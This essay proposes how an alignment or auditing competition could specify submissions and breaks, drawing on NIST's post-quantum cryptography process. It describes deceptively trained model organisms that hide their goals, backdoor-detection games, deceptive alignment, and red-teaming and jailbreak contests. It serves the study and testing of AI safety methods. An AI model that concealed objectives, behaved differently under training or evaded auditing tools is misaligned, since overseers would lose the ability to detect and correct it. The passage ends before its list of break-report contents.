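# What a submission format for an alignment or auditing method competition would need to specify

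## Background: submission packages and the contests that come closest

A submission package is everything an entrant must hand in for a competition entry to be complete. Cryptographers have long depended on such packages. The US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) uses open competitions to choose many of the ciphers and signature schemes that protect data online. It publishes a call, teams submit designs, and other cryptographers spend years publicly trying to break them. The Advanced Encryption Standard (AES), which NIST adopted in 2001, came out of such a contest. Outsiders can attack a design only if the team has specified it precisely, so mundane details like file formats and test values matter a great deal.

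Methods for making AI models safe have no equivalent. Alignment methods are supposed to make a model behave as its developers intend, and auditing methods are supposed to reveal whether it does. Researchers mostly publish both as papers and choose their own models, data and scoring. When a second team tries a method and gets a worse result, it can be hard to tell whether the method failed or the team implemented it incorrectly. A competition could settle such questions if entrants submitted something specific enough to test.

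### Models, training and planted flaws

A language model is a program that produces text, and its output depends on its weights, which are billions of numbers set by training. During training a computer adjusts the weights in small steps so that the model does better on examples or earns a higher score. Fine-tuning is further training, usually on a smaller body of data, that starts from weights which already work. In a competition, the base model is the model that the organizers supply before anyone applies a submitted method to it. (Many researchers use the phrase more narrowly, for a model that has had no fine-tuning.)

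Training also depends on a random number generator, which sets the order of the training examples, among other things. The generator starts from a number called the random seed. Running the same code with a different seed gives different weights, and occasionally a noticeably different model, so a method that worked with one seed may have worked by chance.

A hidden behaviour is something a model does only in certain conditions, or does while denying it. A common type is the backdoor, where a particular word or phrase in the input triggers behaviour the model otherwise never shows. Nobody has a full list of the hidden behaviours in an ordinary model, so it is hard to score a method for finding them. Researchers therefore plant a flaw in a model and see whether the method finds it. They call the altered model a model organism, after laboratory species such as mice and fruit flies.

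Anthropic's *Auditing hidden objectives* describes how the company built a deliberately flawed model. Anthropic's researchers first trained a model on generated documents describing 52 errors supposedly made by reward models, which grade answers during training. They then trained it to exploit 47 of those errors and kept the other five to test whether it had learned a general aim of pleasing the grader, which it would show by exploiting those too, and not just 47 separate habits. The model openly said it wanted a high score, so the researchers also trained it never to say so. Four human teams then investigated a model built this way, and Sheshadri, Gupta and colleagues (2025) later released an open replication. Collections of such models now exist, including the 56 in AuditBench, a benchmark from Sheshadri, Ewart and colleagues (2026).

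### What NIST asked for

The best-documented submission package comes from NIST's search for post-quantum cryptography, meaning public-key encryption and digital signatures that would withstand attack by a quantum computer. *Announcing Request for Nominations for Public-Key Post-Quantum Cryptographic Algorithms* appeared in the Federal Register on 20 December 2016, with a deadline of 30 November 2017. NIST's *Algorithm Specifications and Supporting Documentation* sets out the package's contents. Most of the items can be read as ways to settle disputes that would otherwise arise later.

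The package starts with a complete written specification that includes every operation, equation, table and diagram needed to implement the scheme. Without it, a designer can answer any attack by saying that the attacker misread the design. NIST also wanted a rationale for each important design decision, so that analysts need not guess whether an odd feature is essential or accidental.

Many schemes have adjustable settings, such as the number of equations or the dimension of a vector space. Submitters had to give concrete values for these settings, if possible in several sets that trade speed against security. This prevents the designer of a broken scheme from defending it by saying that users should have chosen larger numbers. NIST also encouraged entrants to include deliberately weak sets of values, to show how the settings affect known attacks.

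Submitters had to provide two versions of their code, both in C. According to NIST's *Optical Media*, the reference implementation had to put clarity ahead of speed and map plainly onto the written specification. The optimized implementation was meant to demonstrate speed on one named type of processor. Both had to follow NIST's published programming interface, a fixed set of function calls, so that one test program could run every entry. Submitters also had to report speed and memory use, along with the processor, clock speed, memory and operating system used for the measurements. Together these rules help prevent disputes over whether one scheme is faster than another or just had better programmers and a better machine.

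Known-answer tests are fixed inputs with their correct outputs. Anyone who writes their own version of the scheme can run it on the inputs and compare its outputs with the correct ones. If they differ, that version is wrong, and an attack on it may not apply to the scheme. Cryptographic algorithms often use random numbers, which would change the output on each run, so NIST told submitters to fix the random bits for the test. It also asked for intermediate values where these would help a programmer find the step that went wrong.

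The submitter also had to make a two-part claim about security strength. One part was a definition of the attack that the scheme resists. A general-purpose encryption scheme must reveal nothing about the target message, even to an attacker who can have chosen messages decrypted, up to 2⁶⁴ of them in NIST's estimates. A signature scheme must prevent an attacker who has collected signatures on up to 2⁶⁴ chosen messages from forging one on a new message. NIST's *Security (Evaluation Criteria)* describes these definitions as stating what the agency will count as a relevant attack, which prevents arguments over whether a given result is an attack at all. NIST considered mathematical proofs of security but did not require them.

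The other part of the claim was a category from 1 to 5 for how much computing an attack must take. NIST tied each category to a well-studied problem rather than asking for an exact amount, because nobody could predict the speed of future quantum computers or rule out new quantum algorithms. The figures below count logic gates, the elementary steps of a computation.

| Category | An attack must cost at least as much as | NIST's estimate of that cost |
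|---|---|---|
| 1 | finding an AES key of 128 bits | 2¹⁴³ classical gates, or 2¹⁷⁰/MAXDEPTH quantum gates |
| 2 | finding two inputs with the same 256-bit SHA3 hash | 2¹⁴⁶ classical gates |
| 3 | finding an AES key of 192 bits | 2²⁰⁷ classical gates, or 2²³³/MAXDEPTH quantum gates |
| 4 | finding two inputs with the same 384-bit SHA3 hash | 2²¹⁰ classical gates |
| 5 | finding an AES key of 256 bits | 2²⁷² classical gates, or 2²⁹⁸/MAXDEPTH quantum gates |

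MAXDEPTH is the longest chain of sequential steps that a quantum computer could perform. NIST put plausible values between 2⁴⁰, about a year's work for the quantum machines envisioned at the time, and 2⁹⁶. An attack on category 1 would need 2¹³⁰ quantum gates at the lower value and 2⁷⁴ at the higher. NIST published this very wide range openly. Because the benchmark problems share the uncertainty, two schemes in the same category are still roughly comparable, and people can compare their speeds without first arguing over whether one is faster because it is less secure.

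Submitters also had to summarize the known attacks on their own scheme and estimate how much computation each would take. When someone publishes a better attack, anyone can check it against that summary to see that it is new and how much it improves on the old ones, and the designers cannot claim they already knew about it.

A separate statement covered advantages and limitations, including unusual vulnerabilities. For schemes meant to use each key only once, NIST wanted a full explanation of what goes wrong if someone reuses a key. Unless the designers disclose it, a failure outside the intended use looks like a break rather than a reason to choose another scheme for some jobs.

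For the last item, NIST required submitters to explain where every constant and table in their algorithm came from, to help rule out back doors. Constants are fixed numbers that can look arbitrary, and a dishonest designer could choose them to create a secret weakness. Suspicion of a back door is very hard to clear up later, because any explanation given then can look like an excuse.

NIST also set administrative rules. Its *Minimum Acceptability Requirements* made public disclosure a condition of entry, and NIST posted the packages it judged "complete and proper" online for anyone to examine. Under NIST's *Requirements for the Submission Packages* (2017), teams that submitted two months early got a completeness check and time to fix their package. After the deadline, teams could change their packages only at set points in the evaluation, so attackers did not have to work against a constantly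 changing design.

### How the packages held up

Teams submitted 82 candidates for NIST's post-quantum cryptography standards, and NIST accepted 69 as meeting the requirements (Alagic, Apon and colleagues, 2022, *Status Report on the Third Round of the NIST Post-Quantum Cryptography Standardization*). NIST narrowed the field to 26 in January 2019 and to 15 in July 2020. In July 2022 it picked four schemes to standardize and kept four more under study. It published the first three standards on 13 August 2024: ML-KEM for general encryption, and ML-DSA and SLH-DSA for signatures (NIST, 2024).

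A complete package does not make a scheme secure, but it makes such failures quick to establish. SIKE, one of the four schemes that NIST kept under study in 2022, was later broken by an attack that took an hour on a laptop. A more recent example is HAWK, a signature scheme that entered a follow-up call in 2022 and passed two rounds of expert review. Anthropic's *Discovering cryptographic weaknesses with Claude* (2026) reports that the company's model Claude Mythos Preview found a better attack on HAWK in about 60 hours, for roughly $100,000 in computing. For the small version, HAWK-256, the attack reduced the expected work to recover a key from 2⁶⁴ to 2³⁸, a factor of about 67 million. The larger versions remain impractical to attack, but they would need keys twice as long to reach their intended security.

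The small version mattered a great deal here. As the cryptographer Matthew Green points out in *Some notes about Anthropic's new results* (2026), the attack on it runs in a few hours, so the finders can share the code and anyone can confirm that it recovers keys and signs messages. The same model also improved an attack on a version of AES with 7 of its 10 rounds, but that attack needs 2¹⁰⁵ chosen messages, so nobody can run it. The model took a week to find it, and two Anthropic researchers then took nearly a month to become confident that it was correct. An alignment contest will also have some breaks that anyone can rerun and others that only experts can assess, and it would do well to follow NIST in encouraging weak test versions.

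On 30 November 2026 Anthropic released papers on lattices, the mathematical structures behind the published standards ML-KEM and ML-DSA. The company's post, which ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Says It Found A Theoretical Way To Crack Encryption* (2026) quotes in full, describes a quantum method that beats earlier ones only at key sizes far larger than anyone uses. Anthropic added that the result lowers its long-term confidence in the type of lattice that both standards use. MeriTalk's *Anthropic Research Reinforces Case for Post-Quantum Migration* reports that a panel of 21 independent cryptographers concluded that the attack falls far short of breaking either standard. The panel could be that definite because the standards fix their parameters, and it compared the resources the new and old methods need at exactly those sizes.

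Five days later, OpenAI and Anthropic said in a joint statement that, while testing unreleased models, each had found weaknesses in the mathematics of some of the cryptography that protects the internet. The findings do not affect NIST's post-quantum standards, which rest on different mathematics, and the companies supported the US government's call to move to those standards faster. They wrote that "systems earn trust by surviving repeated attempts to break them," which is the reasoning behind contests like NIST's.

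### Four things an alignment contest could accept

NIST evaluated encryption schemes and signature schemes separately because they do different jobs. An alignment contest would also need separate tracks, each with its own rules for one of four plausible kinds of submission.

- A training recipe is a full procedure, with data and settings, that turns a given base model into a trained one.
- An auditing tool is software that examines a model and reports whether it has hidden or unwanted behaviour, and which.
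- A trained model is a finished set of weights, which others can then question, probe or attack.
- A safety argument, also called a safety case, is a structured case, with evidence, that a stated system is safe enough in a stated setting.

### What exists in late 2026

As of December 2026, no public contest appears to have accepted alignment methods as complete packages and then opened them to attack. Judging by their titles, none of the 16 official competitions at NeurIPS 2026, one of the largest machine-learning conferences, does this. The closest are the Steerability Challenge, the AIMO Interpretability Challenge and the Predictive AI Evaluation Competition. Several other contests include part of this process.

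Lie detection contests come close to an auditing track. EleutherAI's *Aletheia retrospective* gives a competitor's account of one in which entrants built detectors for lies told by language models. In the black-box category, a detector could read the conversation, question the suspect model, and use a second, weaker model as a trusted judge. Detectors in the white-box category could also read the suspect model's internals, such as its activations, the intermediate numbers it computes while producing an answer. Splitting the contest by access was sensible, since a detector that can read activations has a large advantage over one limited to text. TrojAI is an older, related US government programme for detecting backdoored models.

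In the Anti-BAD Challenge, entrants had to remove planted backdoors from models the organizers supplied, without the training data, a clean copy of the model or any knowledge of the particular backdoor (Anti-BAD Challenge, *Tasks and Application Scenarios*). The challenge's *Competition Rules* capped the final phase at 24 hours on a single graphics processor and five entries per track. The score was the geometric mean of usefulness and backdoor removal (the square root of their product). This is a good choice because a method that removes the backdoor by wrecking the model scores close to zero. The winning team averaged 90.98 out of 100 across six tasks but got only 76.21 on one of the multilingual ones, according to results published in February (Anti-BAD Challenge, 2026). Only the top three teams had to hand over their code and a detailed report, so outsiders can examine little of the other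 entries.

Jane Street, a trading firm, published three language models with backdoors and invited the public to find the triggers. One participant reports in *Looking for backdoors in Jane Street LLMs* that all three were versions of DeepSeek-V3, a model with 671 billion weights. The organizers had not said so, and an average user could not run a model of that size at full precision, so some of the difficulty came from missing information and hardware limits rather than from finding backdoors.

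The closest thing to a recipe track is a research project rather than a contest. In August 2026 Anthropic described AI agents that invent and test training methods, each aimed at one alignment failure. Every agent gets about 30 minutes of training time on one graphics processor and tries to improve scores on safety benchmarks over many rounds. A method may not work by copying the behaviour of the agent or a stronger model. A public contest would need the same rule, or entrants could win by copying a better model's good behaviour. The AlgoPerf benchmark already compares submitted training algorithms under common conditions, but it measures training speed, not safety.

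### A current format: Stanford's evaluation contest

The Predictive AI Evaluation Competition has the most fully specified of the recent formats. AIMS, a Stanford AI measurement laboratory, opened it in April 2026 and accepted code until 20 November. Entries are programs that try to predict how an AI system will do on a test without running the system on it. AIMS's *The Predictive AI Evaluation Competition at NeurIPS 2026* lays out the rules.

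A "subject" is a combination of a model, its harness (the software that drives it), the harness version and the reasoning-effort setting, so the same model in two harnesses counts as two subjects. An "item" is a single question or task. For each subject-item pair, the entry must return the probability that the subject answered correctly.

An entry is a zip file. It must contain a file named model.py with a predict function, which receives a description of the subject and the item and returns a number between 0 and 1. Optional files hold extra data, name up to five existing models for the platform to load, or select which test results to look at. Entrants get a script that checks the zip file, another that gives the code a trial run, and a numbered list of error codes for identifying why an entry failed. A run may last up to eight hours, including set-up. The program may contact approved AI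 services but not search the web.

Entrants submit code rather than predictions because the test data are secret, and the platform runs the code on the hidden items. AIMS randomly assigned whole benchmarks to the training pool or the test pool before preparing the data, so the hidden questions come from benchmarks that are not in the public training data.

Scoring takes account of how much evidence a program needs. The platform reveals 0, 1, 3, 7, 15 and then 31 real results for each subject on each benchmark, and measures the error at every stage. The measure is the Brier score, the average squared gap between the predicted probability and the outcome, where the outcome is 1 for a correct answer and 0 for a wrong one. A perfect program scores 0, and one that always answers 0.5 scores 0.25. The final figure is a weighted average of the six scores:

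0.1·B₀ + 0.2·B₁ + 0.2·B₃ + 0.2·B₇ + 0.2·B₁₅ + 0.1·B₃₁

B₃, for example, is the Brier score after three revealed results. In the organizers' illustration, the Brier score falls from 0.22 with no results to 0.09 with 31, and the final score is 0.14. Four of the six stages involve seven results or fewer, so a program that learns quickly from little evidence does well.

During development, each entry got private feedback on a fresh sample of at most 1,000 subject–item pairs. The feedback identified subjects and benchmarks by fixed code numbers, so a team could gradually learn about the hidden data by submitting many entries. The rules forbid trying to work out what the code numbers stand for, but this relies on trust. Organizers of a higher-stakes contest would probably want a technical barrier.

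For the final evaluation, teams also had to submit their full code, a technical report covering data, method, results and limitations, and instructions that let someone else rerun the work. The organizers rerun it themselves and allow for variation from random sampling and outside AI services. Because of this variation, AIMS can only check whether the results come out about the same "with reasonable effort", whereas NIST could require an exact match on its known-answer tests. A contest in training methods would have the same limitation as AIMS.

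Much of NIST's package has a counterpart in this prediction contest, including a written description, a common interface, fixed computing limits and a check before submission. Unlike under NIST's rules, entrants make no claim about how accurate their program will be and need not list known ways to defeat it. The contest also has no stage at which other teams attack the entries. These omissions are reasonable for a prediction contest because the organizers care about average error. An alignment contest on the same plan would rank methods by average behaviour and provide no way to report a single prompt that makes the winning model dangerous.

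## What a submission claims and what counts as breaking it

Attackers can only refute something that an entrant has claimed, so a contest has to make entrants claim something definite. One general form fits most alignment and auditing methods:

*Method M, applied to any model in class C within budget B, gives property P against any attacker in class A, except with probability e.*

As a formula, for every model c in C and every attacker a in A,

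Pr[P fails for M(c) when a attacks] ≤ e

M(c) is the trained model if M is a training recipe, and the tool's report on c if M is an auditing tool. The probability comes from M's own random choices, such as the training seed. A break of the claim is one permitted model and one permitted attacker for which P fails with probability greater than e.

The designer of an auditing tool might claim that it can take any fine-tuned version of the organizers' base model and, within ten hours on one graphics processor, name the behaviour that someone has planted in it at least 95% of the time. The claim would include cases where that person has read the tool's code and spent 1,000 processor-hours hiding the behaviour. If the claim leaves out any of these details, people could dispute whether a bad result breaks it.

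| Part | In the example | What stays open without it |
|---|---|---|
| M | The tool's exact code | Whether the attacker ran the right version correctly |
| C | Fine-tuned versions of the base model | Whether the model that defeated the tool was too unusual to count |
| B | Ten hours on one processor | Whether the tool would have succeeded with more time |
| P | Names the planted behaviour | Whether a vague answer like "sometimes dishonest" is correct |
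| A | Someone with the code and 1,000 processor-hours | Whether a person with inside knowledge was a fair opponent |
| e | 5% | Whether one failure refutes the claim or was bad luck |

The attacker class A causes the most trouble in practice. *On Evaluating Adversarial Robustness* (2019), a guide to testing defences against hostile inputs, treats the description of the attacker as part of the defence. It argues that without that description, a defence is often either impossible to falsify or trivially easy to falsify. A designer can disqualify each successful attacker after the fact, and an attacker who may overwrite the model's weights can defeat any training method.

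### The chosen-ciphertext game

Cryptographers write such claims as games between an attacker and a referee. The game NIST uses for general-purpose encryption has the unwieldy name IND-CCA2, short for indistinguishability under adaptive chosen-ciphertext attack. (A ciphertext is an encrypted message.)

1. The referee generates a public key and a matching private key, and gives the attacker the public one.
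2. The attacker sends the referee any ciphertexts they like, and the referee returns the decryptions.
3. The attacker picks two messages of equal length and hands over both.
4. The referee flips a coin, encrypts one of the two and returns the result, called the challenge.
5. The attacker may go on asking for decryptions, even of slightly altered copies of the challenge, but not of the challenge itself.
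6. The attacker guesses which message the referee encrypted.

A blind guess is right half the time, so cryptographers measure the attacker's advantage, |Pr[correct guess] − ½|. A scheme is secure in this sense if no attacker with feasible computing power has more than a negligible advantage. This standard is hard to meet because the attacker chose both messages and only has to tell them apart. The attacker gets decryptions in steps 2 and 5 because, in real systems, an outsider can often send altered messages to a server and learn something from its response. For schemes that use a new key for every exchange, NIST accepts a weaker definition in which the attacker gets no decryptions.

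Every part of the general form has a counterpart here. M is the encryption scheme, and C is its published parameter sets. Submitters report B, the resources needed to run the scheme, as speed figures. P is the property that the two encryptions look alike, and e is the negligible advantage. A contains every attacker who asks for at most 2⁶⁴ decryptions and uses less computing than the scheme's strength category requires.

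The limit of 2⁶⁴ decryptions is generous, since a server answering a billion requests a second would need about 585 years to supply that many. NIST still reserved the right to consider attacks that use more. This stops designers from building a scheme that fails just past the limit, but it leaves some uncertainty about which attacks count.

The game also separates the attacker's goal from the attacker's powers, which has proved useful. *Relations Among Notions of Security for Public-Key Encryption Schemes* (Bellare, Desai and colleagues, 1998) combines two goals with three levels of attack. For each pair of the resulting definitions, it either proves that one implies the other or gives a scheme that meets one and fails the other. At the strongest level of attack, the two goals are equivalent, so a scheme that hides which message it encrypted also stops an attacker from turning one ciphertext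 into another with a related meaning.

### The SIKE break

SIKE was one of the schemes that NIST kept under study in July 2022. It was built on SIDH, a 2011 method in which two parties agree on a key by taking secret walks between elliptic curves. Later that month, Castryck and Decru showed how to recover SIKE's private keys in *An Efficient Key Recovery Attack on SIDH*.

To complete the exchange, each party must also publish where its walk sends certain points, and the attack exploits this information. The attacker guesses a small piece of one party's secret, then tests the guess with a theorem that Ernst Kani published in 1997. The right guess leads to an object that splits into two elliptic curves, and a wrong one almost never does. The attacker then moves on to the next piece, so the work for each piece adds up instead of multiplying.

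On a single processor core, breaking the smallest version, SIKEp434, took about 62 minutes. The larger ones took 2 hours 19 minutes, 8 hours 15 minutes and 20 hours 37 minutes. In conference slides under the same title, Castryck and Decru (2023) say the best general attack known before theirs took about p^¼ steps on an ordinary computer, where p is the prime that sets the scheme's size. For SIKEp434, that is roughly 2¹⁰⁸ steps.

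The paper was preliminary, and its general running-time estimate rested on heuristics that the two cryptographers promised to discuss later. This hardly mattered, because anyone can check whether a private key is right. In many other fields, it would have started an argument. The accompanying code solved two challenge problems that Microsoft had posted. In *Castryck-Decru attack on SIKE SIDH*, a talk given two days after the paper appeared, Sutherland (2022) promised a live run against one of them, which carried a $50,000 prize. NCC Group's *Implementing the Castryck-Decru SIDH Key Recovery Attack in SageMath* covers a second implementation, in different mathematical software.

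SIKE's designers had little basis for objecting, since the attack worked on every parameter set they had specified. It also did far more than the IND-CCA2 game requires, because it recovered the private key, which lets an attacker decrypt the challenge and answer correctly every time.

Few results in alignment are as easy to check as a recovered private key. The closest equivalent is probably the trigger of a planted backdoor, because whoever planted it knows the answer and anyone can type it in and see whether the model's behaviour changes.

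### A game for detecting backdoors

*Backdoor defense, learnability and obfuscation* (Christiano, Hilton and colleagues, 2024) presents backdoor detection as a game similar to those used in cryptography. The models in this game are functions that map each n-bit string to 0 or 1, and both players know the class F that the functions belong to.

The attacker knows the defender's method in advance. They choose a distribution D of inputs and a clean function f from F. A random draw from D then fixes the trigger, x\*. Only now does the attacker choose the backdoored function f\*, also from F. It has to give a different answer from f on the trigger, while disagreeing with f on at most a fraction ε of inputs drawn from D:

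Pr[f\*(x) ≠ f(x)] ≤ ε, but f\*(x\*) ≠ f(x\*)

A coin flip decides whether the defender receives f with a fresh random input or f\* with the trigger. The defender sees a complete description of that function, along with the input and the answer, and can draw further examples of the function's behaviour. The defender wins by accepting the clean pair or rejecting the backdoored one, and wins if the attacker's function broke the rules. F is "ε-defendable with confidence 1 − δ" if some method wins with probability at least 1 − δ against every attacker.

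Two of these rules are essential. The defender gets a particular input to judge because earlier work had shown that some backdoors are undetectable from the model alone. The trigger is chosen at random after f is chosen, because otherwise the attacker could swap the roles of the two functions. Suppose every function in F outputs 1 on exactly one input. An attacker who knew the trigger beforehand could choose a "clean" function that outputs 1 on the trigger and a "backdoored" function that outputs 1 on some other random input. The defender would then be unable to tell the two cases apart and could do no better than chance.

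With unlimited computing, the defender's best possible confidence is

max(½, 1 − Θ(VC(F)·ε))

VC(F), the Vapnik–Chervonenkis dimension, measures how flexible the class is. It is the size of the largest set of inputs on which functions in F can produce every possible pattern of answers. Θ means "up to a constant factor". If the dimension is a million, detection is reliable only if backdoored functions differ from clean ones on far fewer than one input in a million.

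The winning method trains a new predictor on a small random sample of the function's outputs and uses it to predict the output on the suspect input. With about 1/(5ε) examples, the sample has at most a one-in-five chance of including a point where f and f\* differ. The defender repeats this with fresh samples, takes a majority vote, and rejects if the vote disagrees with the function. The exact version takes exponential time.

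Defenders with realistic computing power can still protect any class of functions that an efficient algorithm can learn from examples, and some classes that no such algorithm can learn. For decision trees with uniformly random inputs, the defender only needs to check how deep in the tree the input ends up, because an exception for very few inputs has to sit on a long branch. But Christiano and colleagues also proved, under cryptographic assumptions, that no efficient defence exists for the class of all polynomial-size circuits, because an attacker can scramble such a circuit to hide an exception for one input.

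Entrants in an auditing contest should therefore limit their claims about C to a narrow class of models, such as fine-tuned versions of a known base model. A tool that catches every backdoor in any model is probably impossible.

### The five parts of a threat model

A threat model describes class A. *On Evaluating Adversarial Robustness* divides a threat model into goals, knowledge and capabilities. A contest also needs to split capabilities into access and budget, and to specify the order of moves.

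The attacker's goal is the result that counts as success. It has to be specific, because success rates for different goals aren't comparable. The survey *Physical AI* (2026) contrasts a backdoor that makes a system do something the attacker chose with a visual patch that only makes the system worse at its task. A 30% success rate would mean different things for these two attacks.

Knowledge is what the attacker knows about the method and the model. *Adversarial Alignment for LLMs Requires Simpler, Reproducible, and More Measurable Objectives* (2025) describes a scale from white-box, where the attacker has full knowledge and access, to no-box, where the attacker knows nothing and has no direct access. It recommends testing in the white-box setting, because a defence that depends on secrecy fails once attackers learn the secret. The scale combines knowledge with access, but a contest should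 specify them separately, because someone may have read all of a tool's code and still only be able to interact with the target model by sending it text.

*The Attacker Moves Second* (Nasr, Carlini and colleagues, 2025) defines three levels of attacker access to a model. The attacker may have the weights and all internal states, see the scores the model gives each possible next token, or see only the finished output.

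The budget covers queries, computing, working time and people. Nasr and colleagues give their attackers a large amount of computing because they want to know whether a defence works, not how long it takes to beat. They argue that a defence that falls to a cluster of graphics processors in 24 hours is far from cryptographically secure. The argument is sound for research, but contest organizers have to pay for the processors and will need a cap. They should then report that an unbroken entry survived that much effort, rather than call it secure.

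The order of moves determines who commits first and who may respond, and it can greatly change the results. When Nasr and colleagues tailored their attacks to 12 published defences, they got past most of them more than 90% of the time, although the original papers had reported near-zero attack success rates for most of the 12.

### Three kinds of attacker

Alignment contests face at least three kinds of attacker, and they differ on all five points.

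| | A person writing inputs | A person building a flawed model | The trained model itself |
|---|---|---|---|
| Goal | Get a forbidden output or action | Plant a flaw that the tool misses | Whatever aim training produced, if passing the test serves it |
| Knowledge | The published method, perhaps the weights | The tool's code and past results | What the training data and test inputs reveal |
| Access | The model's inputs, perhaps its internals | Full control of training | Its own inputs and outputs |
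| Budget | Queries, time and computing | Training runs and data | The computation behind each answer |
| Order of moves | After the entrant submits | Before or after the tool appears, depending on the rules | After training, which may itself have used the tool |

Prize money will attract the two human attackers, but many alignment researchers worry about the third, a model that might learn to cooperate when it detects signs of training and to stop when those signs are missing. Researchers call this deceptive alignment. Christiano and colleagues designed their game as an analogy for it, with the cooperative model as f and the deceptive one as f\*. They acknowledge that the analogy is imperfect, because the attacker in the game has to work with a random trigger. A deceptive model has no such restriction, since its trigger arises from the training data and the design of the network.

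The proofs therefore do not carry over. Christiano and colleagues are especially wary of defences that train a new predictor, because a similar learning process produced the deception. They are more hopeful about methods that examine how the model computes its answer. The defender also has access to the whole training process, including the data, an advantage that the game leaves out.

Organizers cannot recruit a deceptive model, and a human builder's imitation of one may differ from it in ways nobody can check. A submission should therefore separate any claim about trained models that deceive from any claim about human builders. Catching every planted flaw supports only the claim about human builders.

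### Three hard cases

Suppose a recipe's designer claims that it makes models honest, and three runs with different seeds produce two honest models and one deceptive one. Whether this breaks the recipe depends on the claimed failure rate, e. If the claim allows no failures, one is enough to break it. If the claimed rate is at most 1%, a recipe that fails exactly 1% of the time would produce at least one failure in three runs about 3% of the time (1 − 0.99³), so the result is strong but not conclusive evidence against the claim. If the claimed rate is 10%, the chance of at least one failure is 27%, so the result is unsurprising. One failure in three runs is compatible with a true failure rate from under 1% to about 91% (the exact 95% confidence interval).

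More runs would help, but they are expensive. To be 95% confident that a recipe fails no more than 1% of the time, the organizers would need 299 runs without a failure, or 29 for a limit of 10%. Realistic contests can probably confirm a limit of around 10% for small models, and only a much higher limit for large ones.

Breaking a model is different from breaking a training method. If one run of a recipe produces a deceptive model, anyone who submitted those weights as a trained model would lose, but the recipe has had only one bad run. To break the recipe, an attacker has to show that failures recur on seeds fixed in advance. Otherwise, an attacker could try 300 seeds without disclosing it and have a 95% chance of finding a failure, even if the recipe's failure rate is exactly the claimed 1%.

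Judges at a hacking contest in August 2024 had the same problem, with prompts instead of seeds. *To Err is AI* (McGregor, Ettinger and colleagues, 2024) describes how 495 people at the DEF CON conference looked for flaws in OLMo, an open language model from the Allen Institute for AI. Participants filed 200 reports, each meant to show that OLMo violated its model card, a public document that sets out a model's purpose and expected behaviour. The judges most often rejected reports for showing one instance of a known kind of failure with no sign that it was systematic. They then added $50 payments for interesting single prompts and kept the $500 payments for systematic failures. After one day they stopped paying $50 for jailbreaks, which are prompts that disguise a harmful request to get past safeguards, because so many people had submitted them.

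Their higher standard makes sense for claims about typical behaviour. It would be wrong for a claim that no input can make a model explain how to build a certain weapon, because one successful prompt disproves that claim. The only source of chance is then the model's random sampling, which the organizers can measure by running the prompt a hundred times. Entrants need to state which kind of claim they are making so that the judges don't have to improvise the standard halfway through.

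In the next case, an auditing tool finds the flaw in every test model. Someone then studies its code and builds a new flawed model to evade it, and the tool reports nothing. If A includes builders who know the tool, this is a break. One model can be enough because the builder designed it deliberately, so the tool's designer cannot attribute the miss to an unlucky draw. The organizers only have to rerun the tool on that model enough times to show that the tool misses the flaw at a rate above e.

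A designer could instead claim to catch only flaws planted by people who have never seen the tool. That claim would still hold, but it would lose most of its value once the tool was public. An organizer could reasonably ask for separate figures for builders who know the tool and builders who don't.

Builders should also have to supply a procedure that makes the flaw appear, and the organizers should run it before they run the tool. In the backdoor game, an attacker loses if f\* does not differ from f on the trigger. By the same logic, a builder who escapes detection by weakening the flaw until it barely appears has not broken the submission.

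In the last case, the failure falls just outside the stated scope. For example, a recipe's designer claims honesty in conversations of up to 50 turns, and the model starts lying on turn 53. This cannot count as a break, or stating a scope would be pointless, but users would still want to know about it. AI Village's *Rubric*, the grading guide for the DEF CON contest, had a middle grade called "Concern" for worrying reports that fell short of a violation, and an alignment contest could publish near misses in the same way. The organizers also need to set a minimum scope for each track, because an entrant can make any claim unbreakable by narrowing it enough.

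Sometimes the scope is unclear. OLMo's model card said the model supported all common uses of language models, and one participant, a policy researcher, showed that it readily gave legal advice, some of it wrong or invented. A separate document ruled out legal advice, but the participants had never received it. The judges updated the card to exclude that use. McGregor and colleagues contrast this approach of banning uses after they prove unsafe with listing the permitted uses in advance and treating all others as out of scope. The second approach suits a contest much better, and any ambiguity in the list should count against the entrant who wrote it.

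### Judging without a definition of "aligned"

All this assumes that someone can write down P. Critics could fairly object that nobody agrees on what "aligned" means, so a contest in alignment has nothing to judge. The DEF CON judges faced a small version of this problem, because whether an answer was harmful sometimes depended on why the user wanted it, and some material is illegal in one country and celebrated in another. Longpre, Zhu and colleagues (2026), who designed a common form for reporting AI flaws, concede in *FLARE-AI* that deciding what counts as a flaw "involves normative choices about acceptable AI behavior."

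The usual reply is that a contest can judge narrower, measurable properties instead of alignment as a whole. *Adversarial Alignment for LLMs Requires Simpler, Reproducible, and More Measurable Objectives* recommends this in its title. NIST likewise never defined "secure" in general and relied on narrower definitions such as IND-CCA2. An alignment contest could use properties such as "the tool names the planted behaviour from a list of twenty" or "the model never reveals this password". People with very different values could agree on whether such a property had failed.

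I think the reply is right, but it gives up a lot, because measurable properties can be very different from what people care about. Nasr and colleagues tested one defence, StruQ, by trying to make a model print a fixed phrase instead of doing its task. Anyone can score that test, but a model that passes it might still leak private files. An entrant's model could satisfy twenty such properties and still behave terribly in a way nobody thought to write down.

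Cryptography has the same weakness. A scheme can satisfy IND-CCA2 on paper while a device running it leaks the key through its timing or power use. NIST listed resistance to such leaks as a separate desirable property, along with resistance to misuse, which it admitted was "ill-defined". The weakness is milder in cryptography because theorems show that some narrow properties guarantee others, whereas alignment researchers have no comparable way to show that honesty on a test guarantees honesty elsewhere. The organizers should therefore label a winning entry with the property it satisfied and object when anyone advertises it as "aligned".

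### What a break report must contain

A break report is the attacker's counterpart to the submission package. OpenAI's *Red‑Teaming Challenge* (2025), held on the competition site Kaggle, is a useful starting point. Entrants looked for new flaws in gpt-oss-20b, a model whose weights OpenAI had just released. They could examine the weights but not change them. The contest drew 5,555 entrants and 207 submissions, and offered ten prizes of $50,000. According to Infosecurity Magazine, the model could run on most desktops and laptops with 16 GB of memory, so nearly anyone could check a finding.

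Each team could submit up to five findings, each in a structured file with the prompts, the outputs and a way to reproduce the result. Teams also had to explain their strategy, discovery process, tools, threat analysis and lessons learned in a separate write-up. Findings stayed private until the deadline, with timestamps to establish who came first. The judges scored each finding from 0 to 10 on severity, breadth of harm, novelty, reproducibility and insight into method. A fully scripted run with clear instructions scored 5 on reproducibility, and a 10 required a program that demonstrated the problem automatically across variations.

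The reproducibility scale is worth copying. The other scores suit a search for interesting flaws better than a test of claims. OpenAI's rules gave no precise claim for a finding to contradict, so the judges had to weigh each finding's severity and novelty. In a contest with stated claims, neither affects whether a claim is false. A duplicate scored 0 for novelty on Kaggle, but an independent duplicate of a break is valuable confirmation that the claim is false.

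For an alignment contest, a report would need at least the following:

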